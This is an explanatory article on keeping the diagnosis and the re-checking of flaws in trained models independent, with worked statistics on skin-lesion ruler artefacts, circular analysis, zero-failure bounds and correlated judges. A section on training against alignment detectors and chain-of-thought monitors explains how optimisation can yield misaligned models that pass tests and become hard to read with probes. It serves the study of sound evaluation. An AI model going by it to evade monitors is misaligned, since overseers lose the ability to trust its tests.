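# Independence between diagnosis and verification when debugging learned models

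## How a model is diagnosed, repaired and checked again

Debugging a learned model means finding an unwanted property, changing the model to remove it, and testing whether it is gone. The model may be a classifier of medical images, a language model, or any other system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers often find a problem with a test, repair the model, and then run the same test again. Independence between diagnosis and verification concerns how much the second run adds, which depends on whether it could catch something the first run missed and whether the engineers aimed the repair at the problem or only at the test.

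From here on, a *flaw* is a property of a trained model that its developers want gone, described without reference to the tool that revealed it. The *diagnostic tool* is whatever first revealed the flaw, such as a test set, an explanation method, a judging model or an audit. A *fix* is any change developers make to the model to remove the flaw. The *verification check* is whatever they use afterwards to decide whether the flaw is gone, and it may be the same diagnostic tool.

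### Why there is no faulty line to read

In ordinary software, a programmer can trace a bug to specific lines of code. If a billing program charges some customers twice, the programmer can read the code, find the loop that runs once too often and correct it. The programmer can then see from the corrected code why that loop can no longer cause a double charge. The programmer will still run tests, but they support an understanding already gained from reading the code.

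A neural network's code is usually fine. Its behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights, which an optimisation procedure adjusted until the outputs matched the training labels. Nobody chose any of those weights for a purpose. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, contrast this with an aeroplane, whose wings and wheels have known roles, whereas training yields no description of what each neuron does. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, point out that several neurons can represent the same thing and one neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so finding one neuron that responds to an unwanted feature does not mean having found them all.

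Developers therefore infer both the flaw and its absence from measurements. Absence is harder to infer, because a negative result is equally consistent with a sound model and with a flawed model that the measurement is too weak to expose. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) lists confusing these two cases as a common error in the scientific literature.

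### A ruler beside a skin lesion

Researchers use public collections of skin photographs to train classifiers that tell melanoma from harmless lesions, and some of the photographs show a ruler. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, made a rough count in one such collection and found a ruler or similar measure in about 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones. They attribute the difference to doctors often wanting to show the size of a cancer they have diagnosed. The collection has 2,282 malignant and 19,372 benign images, so at those rates a photograph with a ruler has about a 23% chance of showing cancer, compared with about 11% for the collection as a whole. Training favours any feature that lowers the error, and the networks learned to use the ruler.

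The classifier is flawed because its prediction for a lesion depends on whether a ruler is present. It would raise too many alarms in a clinic where nurses lay a ruler beside every mole, and it could underrate a melanoma where nobody uses one. Researchers have known about the problem for years. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) lists rulers among seven artefacts that its authors marked by hand in two widely used collections, and *CAMEO* (2026) still reports explanations that focus on a ruler in the corner of the image.

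In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) diagnosed this flaw in VGG-16, a standard image network, then applied a fix and checked the result.

**Diagnosis** starts with a trained model and a set of images and produces a hypothesis about what is wrong, usually with examples. The team used heatmaps, which divide the credit for a prediction among the pixels of the image. They also collected the image patches that mattered most to individual internal features, and for one feature the patches showed rulers. The ruler received 24.2% of the credit.

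**The fix** takes in the model, the hypothesis and, as a rule, some training data, and gives out a changed model. Here the team trained the end of the network for ten more passes over the data with an extra term in the training objective:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{explanation error}$$

The explanation error grows when the prediction is sensitive to pixels inside the ruler's outline. The weight λ sets how much accuracy the training may give up to reduce that sensitivity.

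**Verification** takes the changed model and some test images and produces numbers that a person has to judge. The team repeated the heatmap measurement and found that the ruler's share of the credit had fallen to 8.5%. They also cut rulers out of some test photographs and pasted them into others. Accuracy on these altered images rose from 68.7% to 71.8%, while accuracy on the original test images barely changed (80.1% before, 79.9% after). Accuracy is still eight points lower on the altered images than on the originals, but the flaw may not explain the whole gap, because a pasted ruler can also cover part of the lesion.

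The results partway through the repairs are more informative than the final figures. The team corrected the network's reliance on pen marks first, then sticking plasters, then rulers. After the first two rounds, before any penalty on rulers, the ruler's share of the credit in the heatmap had already dropped to 16.8%. Accuracy with pasted rulers was 68.6%, 0.1 points lower than at the start. Anyone who had repeated only the heatmap would have recorded progress on the ruler, although the pasting test showed none. This is one network in one experiment, but it shows that a diagnostic measurement can improve without a change in the underlying behaviour.

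A *residual flaw* is what remains after an incomplete fix, and it may take a different form from the original. Dreyer and colleagues found one in a skin-lesion classifier after searching for neurons that responded to rulers, plasters and reddened skin. They switched off 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer. Accuracy on clean images rose, which looks like success, and a second search for active ruler neurons would presumably have found few or none. But when the team inserted the artefacts into clean photographs, the pruned network was still highly sensitive to them. A reddish tint alone cut its accuracy on non-melanoma images by over 20%. Only retraining on images with randomly overlaid artefacts greatly reduced this sensitivity.

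### Words for how good a check is

The *sensitivity* of a check is the probability that it reports a flaw that is present. The post *calibrating alignment evals* illustrates why this matters with a 97% pass rate, which means something quite different if the evaluation catches 99% of faults than if it catches 60%. The *false-alarm rate* of a check is the probability that it reports a flaw that is absent. A *blind spot* of a check is a kind of flaw that it usually misses.

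A heatmap can make a repair look better or worse than it is. In a controlled experiment, Pahde and colleagues (2023) inserted text into some melanoma photographs, so that networks learned to treat the text as a sign of cancer. For VGG-16, one fix reduced the text's share of the heatmap credit from 76.3% to 12.0%, which made the repair look good. Yet accuracy on images with the text inserted rose only from 19.1% to 32.4%, against 85.4% on the original images. With another network and another fix, accuracy on images with the text rose from 30.2% to 79.4%, while the text's share of the credit stayed at about 65%, so the heatmap would have raised an alarm about a largely successful repair. Some alarms may come from the heatmap method itself. *CAMEO* notes that the method it uses responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges, and a ruler has many of them.

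Inserting the artefact and observing how the model's answers change tests more directly for the flaw as defined above. *ICON decomposition* (2026) measures this for a planted artefact as the model's accuracy on test images where the artefact appears with the same diagnosis as in training, minus its accuracy on clean images. A large positive difference means the model relies on the artefact.

Many checks return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Suppose a ruler detector gives three photographs with rulers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two without rulers scores of 0.5 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.6 catches two of the three rulers and raises no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.3 catches all three but wrongly flags one photograph without a ruler. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the detector's performance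 without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed case scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. There are six ways to pair a photograph with a ruler and one without, and the ruler photograph scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance performance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. To build one for rulers, a researcher runs the network on photographs with and without rulers, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The result is a direction **h** in activation space, and a new image with activations **a** gets the score **h** · **a**. Pahde and colleagues (2025) ranked photographs by such scores and evaluated the ranking with AUROC.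 They found rulers in some of the highest-scoring photographs that people had labeled ruler-free.

A "case" in these definitions can be a photograph or a model. A probe with a high AUROC is good at telling which photographs contain a ruler, but the model may not use the ruler for its verdict, since a network can represent a feature that has no effect on its output. To judge a repair, readers need the check's sensitivity to flawed models, meaning the share of them it detects, and few papers report that.

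### Two ways for the check to depend on the diagnosis

In the first kind of dependence, both checks miss the same flaws. They may use the same input images, all showing the same make of ruler, or the same labels. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) describes an attempt to label rulers automatically by colour, which failed, probably because hairs have similar pixel values. Two checks that relied on such labels would miss the same photographs. Both checks may also use the same judging model to name what a neuron responds to, or examine the same layer of the network.

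Diagnosis and verification may also share an assumption about what the flaw looks like. When Pahde and colleagues (2025) grouped images by the similarity of their heatmaps, they easily found a black circle that appeared in the same place each time. The images with rulers formed a group only when the team used the relevance of internal features instead of pixels. A developer who checked one grouping of pixel heatmaps with another would probably have missed the rulers both times.

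The second kind of dependence arises when developers train the fix against the check, as with a penalty on the heatmap score, or use the check to choose among fixes, as when they produce twenty repaired models and keep the one with the best score. Statisticians call this circular analysis, which Makin and Orban de Xivry describe as using the same data to select what to test and then to test it. The damage depends on how strongly developers optimise against the check. The post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* offers an invented case in which a model that passes has a 50% chance of being sound if developers save the test for the end, and probably only about 10% if they train against it. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some checks are still worth using in training.

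Either kind can occur without the other. Suppose developers crop the rulers out of all training photographs by hand and train a new classifier in the ordinary way, looking at no heatmap until it is finished. Suppose also that the clinic which used rulers had a warmer lamp, and the new classifier has learned the tint. Because a tint covers the whole image, it produces no bright spot on a heatmap, so neither the method that exposed the ruler nor a rival heatmap method reveals it. The two checks share a blind spot even though the developers did not optimise the classifier against either of them.

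Suppose a heatmap revealed the flaw, and the verification check pastes rulers into photographs and counts how many verdicts change. The heatmap shows how credit is distributed inside an image, while the pasting test measures changes in the answers, so there is little reason to expect them to miss the same things. However, the developers make fifty repaired versions with different values of λ and keep the one that does best on the pasting test. Part of that version's score is luck, and part may be a fit to the particular rulers they pasted. The model could still react to a transparent ruler, and the original heatmap might well show it.

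The tint requires a different kind of check. For the fifty versions, repeating the same kind of check with new photographs and new rulers may be enough.

Real projects often mix diagnosis and verification. In their ruler repair, Pahde and colleagues (2023) used the same automatically drawn outlines to choose which pixels to penalise in training, to choose which pixels to count in the heatmap measurement, and to supply the rulers for the pasting test. If an outline covered only half of a ruler, training would not penalise the other half, the heatmap score would not include it, and the pasted copy would lack it.

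### What a second look by the same tool is worth

When the tool that found a flaw no longer detects it after the fix, the result can be interpreted in two opposite ways. One is that this tool is the best one for checking that the flaw is gone, because it has already detected this flaw in this model, which an untried alternative has not, and its readings before and after the fix are directly comparable. The other is that the result is worthless, because a fix based on the tool's findings will remove whatever the tool could detect and may leave the rest.

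In the ruler case, the heatmap reading improved by almost a third while the pasting test did not change, which counts against trusting the tool alone. Yet once the team penalised the ruler itself, both measures improved, so repeating the heatmap measurement provided some information. Bad results are also more reliable than good ones. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) observes that a heatmap centred on the lesion does not yet justify trust in the classifier's reasoning, whereas one centred on an irrelevant region is a usable warning. If a repeat run still finds the ruler, that is reason enough to resume the repair. The value of a clean result depends on how often fixes of that kind succeed and how often the tool misses the problem that remains when a fix fails.

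## What a clean result from the original tool shows

Developers should rerun the original tool after a fix, mainly because it may still detect the flaw. A tool that detected a flaw in a model will usually detect it again if the fix changed nothing. Software engineers call this a regression test. They keep the test that exposed a bug and run it after every later change to check whether the bug has returned.

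As an invented example of how informative a bad result is, suppose half of all fixes of some kind succeed and the tool raises a false alarm on 5% of properly repaired models. If the tool catches 80% of the failed fixes, an alarm means a 94% chance that the fix failed. If it catches only 10%, the chance is still 67%, because alarms are twice as common after a failed fix as after a successful one. This depends on a low false-alarm rate, which not every tool has, as the heatmaps in Pahde and colleagues' planted-text experiment showed.

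### How much a pass is worth

A pass is harder to interpret. Keep the same numbers and imagine 200 fixes, of which 100 succeed. The tool passes 95 of the 100 repaired models. If it catches 80% of residual flaws, it also passes 20 of the 100 models that are still flawed, so 95 of the 115 passing models are sound:

$$P(\text{fixed} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.20} \approx 0.83$$

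Now suppose the failed fixes have changed the flaw into a form that the tool catches only 10% of the time. The tool then passes 90 of the 100 flawed models, and a pass raises the chance that the fix worked from 50% to only 51%.

Real failures are probably a mixture. If half of the failed fixes leave the flaw in its old form and half in the new one, the tool catches 45% of them overall. The value of a pass also depends on how often such fixes work in the first place:

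| Share of such fixes that succeed | After a pass, if the tool catches 80% of residual flaws | If it catches 45% | If it catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54% | 30% | 21% |
| 50% | 83% | 63% | 51% |
| 90% | 98% | 94% | 90% |

In the bottom row, the developers can be confident regardless of the tool's sensitivity, but most of that confidence comes from the fix's track record.

The original discovery shows that the tool can detect the flaw in its original form. A clean result after a fix depends on how reliably the tool detects flaws that remain, which the discovery does not measure. Models that are still flawed after a fix differ from the original ones because the developers aimed the fix at whatever the tool showed most clearly. For example, the network that Dreyer and colleagues pruned still reacted to rulers afterwards. A search for active ruler neurons could have found the flaw every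 time before the pruning and almost never after it. To estimate the detection rate after a fix, someone has to run the tool on models whose fixes are known to have failed.

Running the tool ten times instead of once does not help if the misses have a common cause. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) proves that some false results replicate almost every time. In one of its simulations, the true slope of a line is 20, but the analysis ignores measurement error in the predictor. With 100 data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from 7.94 to 12.37. Further studies of the same design would mostly agree with one another, but all would miss the true slope.

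### Flaws that shrink without a repair

A reading can also improve without any repair. An extreme measurement is usually extreme partly by luck, and that luck does not carry over to the next measurement. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean* (unrelated to regression tests).

Suppose a language model fails 5% of the time in each of 100 categories of harmful request. The testers send 40 requests per category. They should expect two failures in each, but the counts vary, and about three times in four at least one category will have six or more, a rate of at least 15%. The developers pick the worst category, fine-tune the model on it, and test it with 40 new requests. Even if the fine-tuning did nothing, they should expect two failures again, with an almost 99% chance of fewer than six and about a one in eight chance of none.

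Makin and Orban de Xivry describe the same artefact in recordings of neurons. If researchers split the neurons by how active they were before a manipulation, the less active ones tend to become more active afterwards and the more active ones less active, and noise alone can produce this pattern.

A general remedy for the weakness of before-and-after comparisons is a control group, measured at the same time and treated identically except for the intervention. Developers can do this easily because they still have the unrepaired model. They can send the new requests to both versions, and if both fail only 5% of the time, the fix did not cause the improvement. A stricter control is to give the old model a sham fix, such as the same amount of fine-tuning on unrelated data.

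Makin and Orban de Xivry also warn against treating "significant before, not significant after" as evidence of a difference without comparing the two results directly. In the example, failures fell from six in 40 to two in 40. Even before accounting for any selection of the worst category, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.26 for that difference, which is weak evidence that anything changed.

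### Using the same data twice

The 15% figure is misleading because the developers used the same 40 requests to choose the category and to measure how bad it was. This is circular analysis again, and neuroscientists have studied its effect on results. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, scanned people who were judging pictures and tried to decode from the brain activity which task the person was doing and what kind of object the picture showed. They first used all the data to select the measurement points that differed between conditions. Then they split the data into a training half and a test half, as good practice requires. Accuracy was above 90% for both, where chance is 50%.

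They obtained equivalent results when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. Once they selected the measurement points without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, task decoding also fell to chance, while object decoding fell to about 75% and remained significant. So the task result was spurious, and the object result was real but exaggerated.

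The bias remains even when the discovery is correct. In a simulation by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, a brain region responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They correctly located the region by comparing A with D, then used the same data to compare A with B. The response to A appeared significantly stronger in 20 of 100 runs, when a valid test should give about five. Similarly, the measured size of a real flaw will tend to be too high at discovery, so a re-test on new inputs will tend to show improvement regardless of the fix's effect.

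Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one such analysis in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) estimates that more than three thousand studies in a decade were affected by a related problem, in which circular reasoning makes existing knowledge look like a discovery.

In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (2010), Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues separately answer the same questions, and they disagree about how much harm circularity does. Edward Vul calls circular estimates of an effect's size meaningless, because nobody knows how inflated they are. Thomas Nichols agrees that the estimates are biased but thinks circularity causes few false findings, and he notes that the bias vanishes as the true effect grows. His point about large effects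 is useful for judging repairs. If a category failed 32 times out of 40 and now fails twice, luck cannot account for the change. Luck is harder to rule out when someone picked a moderate flaw from a long list.

Devezer and colleagues argue that reusing data is legitimate whenever the analysis accounts for what the researcher already did with the data, including any choice of which subgroup to examine. They object to the blanket rule that researchers may use data only once. The t-test, for example, uses the same sample to compute a mean and a standard deviation, and it is valid because its inventor worked out how the combined statistic is distributed.

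A single category with a 5% failure rate would fail at least six times in 40 only about 1% of the time, but that is the wrong figure to use here. The relevant figure is the chance that the worst of 100 such categories would fail that often, which is about 75%, so six failures prove little. If the category had failed ten times, the developers could conclude from the original data alone that it really is worse than the rest, because the worst of 100 would reach ten failures only about 0.2% of the time.

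The objection is correct, but it applies only when someone can write down the selection rule. Engineers who browsed some outputs, followed a hunch and tried a few fixes usually cannot reconstruct their rule, so testing on new inputs with a control is easier for them than working out the right correction.

### What zero failures rule out

Often the re-test finds no failures, which makes the remaining risk hard to estimate. Surgeons have the same difficulty when they report a series of operations without a death. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a simple rule for such cases. After zero events in *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30.

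The rule follows from one line of algebra. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the data do not exclude:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The upper limit on the failure rate is 1% after 300 clean trials but about 7% after 40, which is higher than the 5% rate that the category in the earlier example had all along.

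Many safety evaluations use far fewer trials per prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four language models on about 225 prompts from a public safety benchmark, with three samples per prompt. In 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs, no sample failed. By the exact formula, three clean samples are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. When Broadwater drew up to 100 samples from the same prompts, many that had looked safe sometimes failed, and for most prompts the estimated rate settled only after about 20 to 50 samples.

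A bound is also easy to misuse as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should state what they already know as a prior distribution, and that an upper limit chosen for caution can backfire in later calculations. Priors meant to express ignorance can give different estimates. After 300 clean trials, a uniform prior gives an expected failure rate of 0.33%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.17%. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, take a more cautious approach for safety-critical software. They consider a collection of priors and report the lowest probability of failure-free operation that any of them yields.

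The algebra also assumes independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can produce dangerously optimistic claims. If the 300 trials are 10 prompts sampled 30 times each, and each prompt either always fails or never does, there are only 10 independent observations, and the limit is 26% instead of 1%. Brain researchers have the same problem with repeated scans of a few people. In the 2010 discussion by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, Martin Lindquist says that splitting one person's data is enough for a claim about that person, but a claim about the population requires splitting the data across people. By the same reasoning, more samples from old prompts support claims only about those prompts.

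A valid bound therefore covers only the inputs that the testers sampled. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that can miss. The researchers gave 313 harmful queries to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the queries, but when they drew 10,000 random samples per query, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of them. Errors by the judging model could inflate the second figure, since a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would by itself flag 63% of the queries. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of the queries for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the result.

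Wording mattered even more. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the queries, without trying to trick the tested models. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully about once in a million tries. For one of the 25 paraphrases, the estimate was 19%. A tester who collected 10,000 clean answers to the original question could correctly claim a failure rate below 0.03% on that question, but would know nothing about the failure rate on the paraphrase. The 19% is the worst of 25 estimates, so luck may have inflated it, but not by enough to explain the whole difference. Direct sampling of the worst paraphrases also agreed with the estimates.

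Estimating such small probabilities by plain sampling would take millions of answers. Angell and colleagues instead alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the alteration:

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe version give to answer *xᵢ*, and *h* is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Five hundred samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Counting rare failures therefore takes fewer samples, but a failure that the judge misses still counts as zero.

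### Discarding failures or training against the test

All the calculations so far assume that developers apply the test to a finished model. A pass means much less if they also train against the test, as Matt MacDermott argued in the 2025 post that supplied the earlier figures of 50% and 10%. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a later post about using such tests in training, restates the argument. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer.

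MacDermott imagines developers with a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce a misaligned model, roughly one that pursues something its developers do not want. Their test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. In one strategy, they train a model, test it at the end of training, and discard it and try another idea if it fails. Out of 1,000 such models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. On average, the developers train between five and six models for each one that passes.

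In the other strategy, they add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. MacDermott assumes that a small change to the weights can turn a misaligned model that fails the test into a misaligned model that passes. Training will probably find that change. Almost every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, whereas the 10% is a judgement about where training is likely to lead. MacDermott compares the two strategies to two ways of looking for a French speaker. The first is to ask strangers to translate a sentence. The second is to put up a poster that shows the sentence and offers a large prize for translating it, but people who read the poster can look up the translation.

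Developers who try one fix after another until the heatmap is clean follow something like the first strategy. Pahde and colleagues followed the second when they penalised the ruler's influence on the explanation during training, so the later fall in the ruler's heatmap share was weak evidence on its own. Much practical work lies between the two, because developers use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next, and they usually want the best score rather than any score above a threshold. MacDermott accepts this, and expects much less distortion from it than from training directly on the test.

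One objection is that the ideas may not each have an independent 10% chance of working. Aligning models may be easy, in which case many of the ideas work, or hard, in which case almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50%, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out and the chance is back at 10%. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. Fixes often resemble this case because developers base them all on one diagnosis, so they fail together if the diagnosis is wrong. Anyone judging a pass should therefore ask how many earlier attempts failed.

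MacDermott also concedes that the numbers may be too generous. If only 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, saving the test for the end raises the chance that a passing model is aligned to only 2%. Several moderately good tests could together be as informative as one very good test, if they miss different things.

A published reply disputes that training and validation are fundamentally different. For any way of training, the same equation holds:

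$$\text{odds of alignment after a pass} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \text{odds before the test}$$

Training against the test usually pushes the fraction towards 1, which makes a pass uninformative. It may also raise the odds of alignment before the test, if the penalty steers the model towards what the developers wanted. Suppose it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% and made the test useless. A passing model would then have a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% if the test were kept out of training. Training could also make misaligned models better at passing than aligned ones, in which case a pass would be evidence of misalignment. The reply adds that organisations have limited patience and money for discarding expensive training runs. A short fine-tune is much cheaper to repeat.

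The equation is right and is consistent with MacDermott's example, in which the penalty does not change the share of aligned models. Which case applies has to be settled by experiment, and experiments on training against detectors have supported both. Even in the 60% case, nearly every model passes, so the developers can no longer tell from the test whether the share is 60% or still 10%, and they need another check.

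That other check can be more or less independent of the checks used in training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that the important factor is how much their failures overlap. The post quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who expects that developers who train against one fixed probe can probably train a new probe afterwards that still works. If they instead retrain the probe every hundred steps and keep penalising the model, he thinks the model will likely become hard to read with probes.

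## Choosing a second check that misses different flaws

Developers can calculate how much a second check adds if they know which flaws each check tends to miss. The tool from the earlier example catches 80% of residual flaws in their old form but only 10% of those in a new form. If failed fixes leave the two forms equally often, one run misses 55% of residual flaws. If a second run were independent of the first, about 30% (0.55 × 0.55) would get past both runs. But the second run has the same weakness, even on fresh inputs, so both runs miss 4% of the old-form flaws (0.2 × 0.2) and 81% of the new-form ones (0.9 × 0.9), an average of 42.5%.

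Suppose the developers follow the tool with a different check, which misses 90% of the old-form flaws and 20% of the new-form ones. Alone, this check is no better than the tool, because it also misses 55% of flaws overall, but together the two miss only 18% of each form. With the same success and false-alarm rates as before, passing the tool a second time raises the chance that the fix worked from 63% to 68%, whereas passing the different check instead raises it to 83%.

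### Why separate checks can miss the same flaws

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, derived the general rule for finding faults in software. Let θ_A(i) be the probability that check A misses flaw *i*, and let E stand for the average over all flaws, weighted by how common each one is. Then:

$$P(\text{A misses}) = E[\theta_A]$$

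$$P(\text{A misses twice}) = E[\theta_A^2] = (E[\theta_A])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta_A)$$

$$P(\text{A and B both miss}) = E[\theta_A \theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The variance in the second line is never negative, so two runs of one check always miss at least as much as two independent runs would. The two miss rates are equal only if the check misses every flaw equally often, which no real check does. A first miss suggests that the flaw is hard for this check, so the second run will probably miss it too. In the extreme case, a tool always gives the same answer on the same inputs. Its miss probability for each flaw is 0 or 1, and squaring changes neither number, so a second run catches no additional flaws.

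Two different checks do better together than independent checks would when their covariance is negative, meaning that B tends to catch the flaws that are hard for A, as with the 18% above. The covariance is positive, and the pair does worse, when the flaws that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B.

These formulas assume that the two checks fail independently on any given flaw. Their misses can still be correlated across flaws, because some flaws are hard for both checks to find. For example, if two teams write test prompts for a language model without talking to each other, but both write only in English, both will miss a flaw that appears only in Swahili. If the teams also shared prompts or a judging model, their results would be correlated even on a single flaw, and the true overlap would probably be larger than the formulas give.

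Knight and Leveson reported the classic experiment on this problem in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). In it, 27 students at two universities separately wrote programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. On a million further tests, six programs never failed and the worst failed less than 1% of the time. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of those tests, when independent failures would have produced fewer than 130 such tests.

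The shared faults were mostly subtle. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would not have made such coincidences much rarer.

AI coding agents show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to agents from several companies and tested 48 of the resulting programs, written in three programming languages. They counted 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Voting among three programs still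 reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131.

For a repaired model, the written description of the flaw serves as the specification. If different teams build their checks from the same description, the checks will likely all miss whatever it leaves out.

### Reading code and running it

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated their model with an experiment on railway signalling software. After basic training in signalling, students either read the code for faults (the checkers) or ran the program and looked for wrong behaviour (the testers). The experimenters had planted eight faults in each of two programs, all detectable by either method. The results cover 27 checkers and 36 testers. For each fault, the share of checkers who missed it estimates θ_A, and the share of testers who missed it estimates θ_B.

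The second program is small enough to work by hand. The last three columns multiply the miss rates within each row:

| Fault | Checkers who missed it | Testers who missed it | Two checkers both miss | Two testers both miss | One of each both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 8% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 81% | 28% | 66% | 8% | 23% |
| 3 | 59% | 50% | 35% | 25% | 30% |
| 4 | 15% | 94% | 2% | 89% | 14% |
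| 5 | 44% | 28% | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| 6 | 30% | 78% | 9% | 60% | 23% |
| 7 | 22% | 81% | 5% | 65% | 18% |
| 8 | 78% | 28% | 60% | 8% | 22% |
| **Average** | **44.0%** | **49.3%** | **25.3%** | **32.9%** | **17.9%** |

If their misses were independent, a checker and a tester would both miss 21.7% of faults, the product of their average miss rates. The actual rate is lower because the covariance between their miss rates across faults is negative. For instance, testers nearly always missed fault 4, but checkers usually found it.

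In the first program, the covariance was slightly positive. One checker and one tester together missed 19.9% of the faults, compared with 19.4% under independence. Two checkers missed 23.5% and two testers missed 28.2%, so a second check can be worth having even if its misses overlap with those of the first. With both programs pooled, two rounds of checking miss 24.4% of the faults, two rounds of testing miss 30.6%, and one of each misses 18.9%.

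Much of the difference comes from one kind of fault. Engineers have to translate the permitted routes of trains into machine-readable labels, and they make mistakes. Checkers missed 70% of the faults in code that used these labels, while testers missed 29%. Of all other faults, checkers missed 33% and testers missed 55%.

The 18.9% is a calculation from separate miss rates, since nobody ran a checker and a tester as a team. The participants were also students, and sixteen faults are few. Some of the advantage of mixing, however, is a matter of algebra. The square of θ_A − θ_B cannot be negative, and averaging it over all flaws gives:

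$$E[\theta_A \theta_B] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E[\theta_A^2] + E[\theta_B^2]\right)$$

Running each check once therefore never misses more flaws than the average of running A twice and running B twice. If repeating A is as good as repeating B, running one of each is at least as good, and strictly better unless A and B are equally likely to miss each flaw. If one check is much stronger, repeating it can still be the best choice.

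### Language models as judges

Developers often have one language model judge the answers of another. They may add judges from other companies, hoping that these will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

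Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for those similarities. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain some of this, because accurate models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grading model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A judge that shares a misconception left in a repaired model will miss it for the same reason.

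Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how little a panel of similar judges adds. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the most common label among 100 human annotators as correct, marked each judge right or wrong on each sentence pair, and computed the correlation between the errors of every two judges. The mean correlation was 0.391.

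To turn a correlation into a number of votes, compare how much an average of several judges varies. With *k* independent judges, each with variance σ², the variance of the average is σ²/*k*. If every pair of judges has correlation ρ, it is (σ²/*k*)(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance:

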